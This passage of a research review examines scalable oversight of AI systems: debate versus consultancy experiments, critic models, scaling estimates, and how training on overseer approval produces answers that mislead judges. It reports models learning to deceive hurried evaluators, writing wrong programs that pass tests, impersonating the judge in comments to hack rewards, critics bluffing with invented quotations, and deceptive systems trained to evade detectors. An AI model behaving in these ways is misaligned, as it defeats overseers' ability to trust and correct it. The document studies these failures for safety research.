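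Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned would carry over to another question. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second. Neither score is significantly better than guessing, and part of the difference could come from the questions. Final scores in the two debate experiments were similar, at 57.6 and 58.4 per cent, and they take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the samples are so small that the true difference between the experiments could be 13 to 15 points in either direction.

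### Whether people who begin wrong end up right

Overall accuracy combines people who correct a mistake with people who abandon a right answer. The published percentages from the two studies of debate are detailed enough to separate them:

| Subject and method | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
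| Technologies, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technologies, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Many people who started with a wrong answer changed their minds, but most did not. Debate corrected them no more often than a single adviser did, even though the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. But far fewer people gave up a right answer after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Having an opponent challenge a misleading argument seems to protect people who are already right more than it helps those who are wrong.

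Accuracy rose by 16 points in the technology study and 7 in the COVID-19 study because more people in the technology study began with a wrong answer (59 per cent, compared with 37 per cent). The gain was larger even though debate corrected a smaller share of the wrong answers about technologies than about COVID-19. If people in the COVID-19 study had corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the technology study's rates, their accuracy would have risen from 63.2 to 69.5 per cent, close to the 70.1 per cent they actually reached.

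A wrong general belief did not make mistakes noticeably harder to correct. Among people who answered wrongly before debates about technologies, 13 of the 36 with the false general belief changed to the right answer afterwards, as did 6 of the 18 with the true one. In the COVID-19 debates, sceptical judges corrected 46 per cent of their wrong answers and mainstream judges corrected 43 per cent.

People were less likely to correct mistakes they were confident about. In the COVID-19 debates, they corrected 62 per cent of their initial wrong answers when their confidence was at most 40 out of 100, but only 33 per cent when it was 70 or more. With consultancy, people corrected 42 per cent of their confident mistakes, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also found slightly larger gains among less confident people, but the difference was not statistically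 significant. Debate may therefore be better at filling gaps in people's beliefs than at changing beliefs they are sure of.

The debate studies differ from those of Recchia and colleagues in what people knew about the answerer. In a debate with assigned sides, people have no reason to favour either side before they read the arguments. People who have seen a usually reliable model's answer have good reason to favour it, even on questions the model gets wrong. Overseers of real AI systems will often be in this position, since they can see or guess the system's answer.

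### Groups and confident people

Carro and colleagues found that 61.3 per cent of people answered the technology questions correctly after reading a debate, compared with 74.0 per cent of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could use this by acting only on confident verdicts, though many questions would be left undecided. Doing the same after consultancy would be a mistake, because consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

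Voting also helped. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent.

The benefit was uneven. Groups in which most members held the true general belief were right 86.1 per cent of the time in the weighted vote after the debate. Groups in which most held the false one improved from 19.4 to 44.4 per cent, so most of them still chose the wrong answer. In a separate experiment, discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent after reading a debate and 62.2 per cent after discussing it.

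AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate could add little.

Carro and colleagues tried to create AI judges that started out wrong by instructing models to hold the false general belief. After the models read the debates, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept giving wrong answers may just have been following the first part.

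The effect of discussion among AI judges depended on the makeup of the panel. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Judges in the mixed panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference.

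### The gap between overseer and answerer

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, and Gemma too weak to follow their arguments. This explanation fits the human results poorly, since people were presumably furthest behind the debaters and still improved.

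Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the gap using only AI judges. A model wrote a solution to a problem, a second copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Such verdicts could serve as rewards in training. The critic could agree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend a position it would not have chosen. In the comparison method, the first copy defended its solution with no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

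Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises overseers who accept everything. For the correct solutions, precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the true-acceptance rate. These combine into

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

The same calculation on the judge's rejections gives a second F1, for wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If an answerer is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 75 per cent. But its F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

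Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models:

| Answerer and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
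| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before.

The gap in problem-solving ability does not predict where a critic helps. On the programming tasks, the first two pairs have almost the same gap, about 9 points, but only one of them benefited. The third pair has a larger gap and did not benefit. In all the successful pairs, the critic could tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by reading the solution alone.

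In the three pairs that benefited from a critic, the judges also checked what the critic said. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, mostly summarising the critic's opinion instead. Both pairs that did not benefit had a critic with no advantage and a judge that checked less, so five pairs are too few to show whether either problem alone would prevent a benefit.

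After a single statement from the critic, further rounds of debate made no measurable difference to how well judges did. One independent critique may therefore be enough for an overseer who only needs a verdict, at least on problems like these.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight gets harder as the gap grows. They measured ability by Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on who beats whom. If the answerer's rating is *D* points above the overseer's, then

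**probability that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))**

With equal ratings this is 50 per cent. With a gap of 400 points it is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, because a general rating does not directly measure how well a model judges debates. They then estimated how these two ratings change with the model's general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. On a set of questions that people can get wrong because of common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but judges did about equally well whichever models were debating.

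From these trends, Engels and colleagues calculated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time when the answerer's general rating is 400 points higher. Tossing a coin would succeed 50 per cent of the time. The calculation allows a chain of overseers, each overseeing a slightly stronger system, and uses the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. If an answerer is right 30 per cent of the time, and the overseer correctly judges about 51.7 per cent of the correct answers and the same share of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has about a 31 per cent chance of being correct.

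The 51.7 per cent comes from fitted lines, not from observed debates across such a gap, and it could be very different for other questions. Engels and colleagues tried three other sets of questions, and on one of them stronger models were hardly better as judges. The trend is also hard to interpret because the questions did not get harder as the models improved. As Recchia and colleagues point out, stronger judges may have done better simply because they already knew more of the answers.

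## Answers selected for the overseer's approval

Nobody had trained the AI systems in these experiments to win over the judges who took part. Developers do train real systems on their overseers' verdicts, so acceptance rates measured before such training may not hold after it.

The overseer in the first worked example accepted 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and 79 per cent of the accepted answers were correct. Suppose training makes the wrong answers more convincing without making them any rarer, and the overseer now accepts 60 per cent of them. With the same prior odds of 0.43, the odds that an accepted answer is correct become

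**0.43 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.64**

An accepted answer now has a probability of about 39 per cent of being correct. Out of 1,000 answers, the overseer still accepts 270 correct ones, but now accepts 420 wrong ones instead of 70. Total acceptances roughly double, from 340 to 690, so an overseer who tracks only approval would think the system had improved greatly.

Selecting answers for approval can make an overseer accept more wrong answers even if the overseer's beliefs stay the same. Suppose that one wrong answer in ten passes because it fits a false belief of the overseer's, and that the system can predict which ones do. If the system drafts nine independent wrong answers to a question and submits the one most likely to pass, the overseer will approve it with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a wrong answer submitted without selection.

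Random errors, such as those caused by tiredness, would not raise the rate in this way, because the system cannot predict which draft the overseer will approve.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with human judges. They trained small language models to score well on stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. In one task, 35 people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

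| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Change in approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only on questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates cannot have risen because the model got different questions wrong.

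In a pilot study, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, the programming task rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote, including tests it had not seen before. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58.3 per cent, but only the untrained model's program failed a student's test.

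Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the reward for approval was the main cause of the problem. Participants spent slightly longer on programs from the model trained for approval, so they were not careless. But they were short of time, and the study did not test whether more time or expertise would have kept them from being misled. The study therefore measures how selection for approval misleads hurried people who know the subject, and people who do not know it may be easier to mislead.

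*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study with a similar result, reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of its responses the top rating. On a test set about marketplaces, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications and misleading but literally true statements.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a bias in the raters grows during training. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training changes the probability of each possible answer as follows:

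**new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)**

The number *β* measures how strongly training optimizes for the reward. Suppose that 20 per cent of a system's answers agree with a user's false belief, and that the reward model gives each of these one point more than an answer that corrects the user. The share that agree rises to 40 per cent when *β* is 1 and to 83 per cent when *β* is 3. If the system had never agreed with the user, the share would stay at zero, because this model of training can only amplify answers the system already gives.

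A small amount of selection can make a reward look safer than it is. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the effect of selection as it gets stronger. Suppose half of a system's answers agree with the false belief and half correct it. All the corrections score 1. One in ten of the agreeing answers is so persuasive that it scores 3, and the rest score 0. If a developer generates four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the share that agree falls from 50 to 23 per cent. With 100 answers it rises to 99 per cent, because at least one of them is almost certainly persuasive.

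To see how common biased rewards are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Approval was therefore a helpful signal on most questions, but an overseer who does not know the answers cannot tell which ones.

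Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop training from increasing it. Their formula applies the penalty only where the user's belief is false, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. They also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. If they are right, using separate raters would help with unusual misconceptions but not with widespread ones.

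### Persuasive styles in debates

A debater can expose an opponent's persuasive wrong answer, but people who judge debates have biases too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the style of an argument could sway them. AI systems debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a style aimed at a particular bias:

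- anchoring on the first information received
- a preference for longer answers (verbosity bias)
- a tendency to find technical language credible (pro-jargon bias)
- a failure to notice faulty logic (fallacy oversight)

The side that used the style told the truth in half of these debates, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for a correct answer. On average, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so it is unclear from this study which of them mattered.

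Liu and colleagues used only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Their result therefore probably overstates the effect of an ordinary long or technical argument. It may be closer to the effect of training, which would also favour arguments that had already worked on a judge. But they told the systems which styles to use, so the study does not show that training would produce the same styles. They also did not test debates in which both sides used these styles, where the effects might cancel out.

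Only 30 per cent of participants could say which side was biased, and they chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the style may have made them less likely to choose that side, although they may just have been more careful readers.

People were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so it could also come from differences between the stories.

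### Work without clear criteria

The researchers can look up the solution to a detective story. Bowkis and colleagues consider work that has no such answer key. They are concerned with a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make more capable AI systems safe.

A "crisp" task has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and a "fuzzy" task does not. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, even if they could not say exactly what makes it a bus. "Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about whether a stronger one would deceive its developers.

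Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers may find errors in AI agents' research harder to spot than errors in human research, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Agents may also produce more work than people have time to review carefully, or rely on arguments that no human can follow.

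The evidence for these reasons varies. Wen and colleagues directly observed the effect of training for approval, while arguments beyond human understanding are mostly a concern about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains errors and that many of current systems' errors are fairly easy to catch.

Even if every individual study is sound, developers can go wrong when they combine them. Suppose that ten papers each double the odds that a new system is safe. If the papers are independent, even odds become 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten depend on one theory of how such systems behave, that the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The risk is then

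**0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%**

A hundred more papers based on the same theory could not reduce the risk below 5 per cent. Agents that share training data and methods are especially likely to make the same assumptions in their research, and human reviewers who share those assumptions may not notice them.

Science often recovers from shared mistakes because later results expose them, as experiments exposed the mistaken belief in the aether. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They doubt it can work for the safety of very capable AI systems, because developers might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. Developers can get feedback earlier by testing their methods on weaker systems, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work there may fail on systems more capable than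 people.

### A panel that rewards reassurance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, gives an example of how approval can preserve a shared mistake. He imagines that in 2020 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy wants to train an AI system to tell it honestly if its forecast of human-level AI around 2050 is groundless, but may train the system only on material the foundation has produced. Whenever the foundation runs an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who reassures them that AI is even less dangerous than they think. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could use those verdicts to train a system with better views than the foundation's.

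Suppose the panel approves 10 per cent of correct essays, because most of them are alarming, and 90 per cent of wrong ones, because most of them are reassuring. The panel is then nine times as likely to approve a wrong essay as a correct one, so its approval is strong evidence that an essay is wrong, and training on its verdicts would make the system worse.

Some people replied that the example was unfair to the foundation, because 2050 was a median and the report behind it gave human-level AI about a 15 per cent chance of arriving before 2036. This is a fair point about the forecast, but Yudkowsky's argument would hold for any mistake the judges share.

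A more substantial reply was that an AI system could learn how thoughtful people change their minds, rather than what they currently conclude. Developers would first build a system that imitates three months of a good researcher's work. Copies of it would help build and check a system that imitates six months, copies of that one would help with a system that imitates twelve, and so on. Each overseer would only have to judge a successor slightly more capable than itself, by checking whether it responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do.

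Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Another critic objected that several researchers working for three months cannot always replace one who works for six months, because some steps have to follow others. The proposal's defender agreed that small errors could build up along the chain, but expected good imitations of careful researchers to look for them. He also said the chain was only an illustration, and people's main task was to make sure the first systems were not deceiving them.

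The proposal would help a panel that can recognise good reasoning even when it dislikes the conclusion, but Yudkowsky's panel may not be able to do that. People who reject every alarming essay will probably also find fault with its reasoning, so a system trained to reason in ways they approve of could learn to avoid alarming conclusions.

A more practical suggestion from the same discussion is to keep some checks out of training. Suppose half of all newly trained systems are deceptive, and a detector passes 90 per cent of the honest ones and 10 per cent of the deceptive ones. If developers discard every system that fails, 90 per cent of those that pass will be honest. If they instead train a failing system until it passes, it may only learn to hide its deception, and the detector could end up passing nearly every deceptive system.

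Discarding systems is still selection, although much weaker. If a developer's methods produce only deceptive systems, nine independent attempts have a 61 per cent chance of yielding at least one that passes the detector. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a system is honest if it took many attempts. The detector also has to work on the kind of deception that training produces. Wen and colleagues tried a method that is almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The method did little better than chance on the models Wen and colleagues had trained for approval.

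### Training a critic alongside the answerer

Developers could also train a critic to find mistakes the overseer misses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to debate made their judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, while training them for consultancy brought no such gain.

Those debaters argued for assigned sides, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that chose its own answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not learn during the experiment. In the comparison method, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and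 the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

**MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))**

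Here *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and correct answers the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. When the false-acceptance rate of the overseer in the opening example rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the coefficient falls from 0.77 to 0.30.

Without Bob, the judge's reliability fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to add comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak:

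| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Developers who do not know the correct answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

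Alice may have taken longer to exploit the judge in the debate runs partly because she was learning more slowly. These runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate for stability, and only half of each batch trained her to write solutions.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, Alice learned to exploit it even faster. Asking her to write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her performance then declined faster. Splitting an answer into small pieces evidently does not protect an overseer if the answerer can still choose pieces that look right.

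Bob can exploit the judge too. When his critiques had no length limit, they grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left him less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge in training unless something restrains them. Instructions did not restrain Bob, who learned to attack correct solutions even when told to confirm them, because he got more reward when Alice lost.

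When a critic wins unfairly, the overseer rejects a correct answer. This may do less damage in training than accepting a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues note that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed more, often by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and Alice's accuracy almost matched that of debates with the normal judge. This is encouraging for weak overseers, but the problems still had definite answers, and the normal judge was not far behind Alice, since it could solve about 67 per cent of them itself.

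Results from other 2026 experiments are less clear. In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics. The debaters' answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for that model, which could already solve most of them.

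*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) selected winning answers instead of training a model to produce them. Where selection began to exploit the judge's mistakes, more rounds of debate reduced this exploitation. Also selecting the critic's arguments made no measurable difference. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, by contrast, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic.

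### Learning from tasks that somebody can check

Developers might avoid an overseer's biases by training a system only on tasks with reliable answers and hoping that what it learns carries over to tasks without reliable answers. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but want it to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. The system could learn the quirks of the existing tests and little about honesty, even though the two tasks seem to require similar knowledge. Developers cannot measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the new experiment, which is the task they wanted help with.

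Tricks for fooling a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than problem-solving skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their problems, its performance on new problems suffered more if its reward came from correct answers than if it came from the judge. They suggest that a trick that fools a judge works on almost any question, while each kind of mathematical problem requires its own skills. If so, training a system on even a few tasks where it can fool the judge might affect its behaviour on many others.

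Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test whether skills carry over. Developers can use sandwiching, with experts checking the results, or they can give a system problems that people solved after its training data ended and compare its work with what those people found. Neither test detects mistakes that the experts share. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a system until it passes will also be selecting for approval again, this time from the experts.
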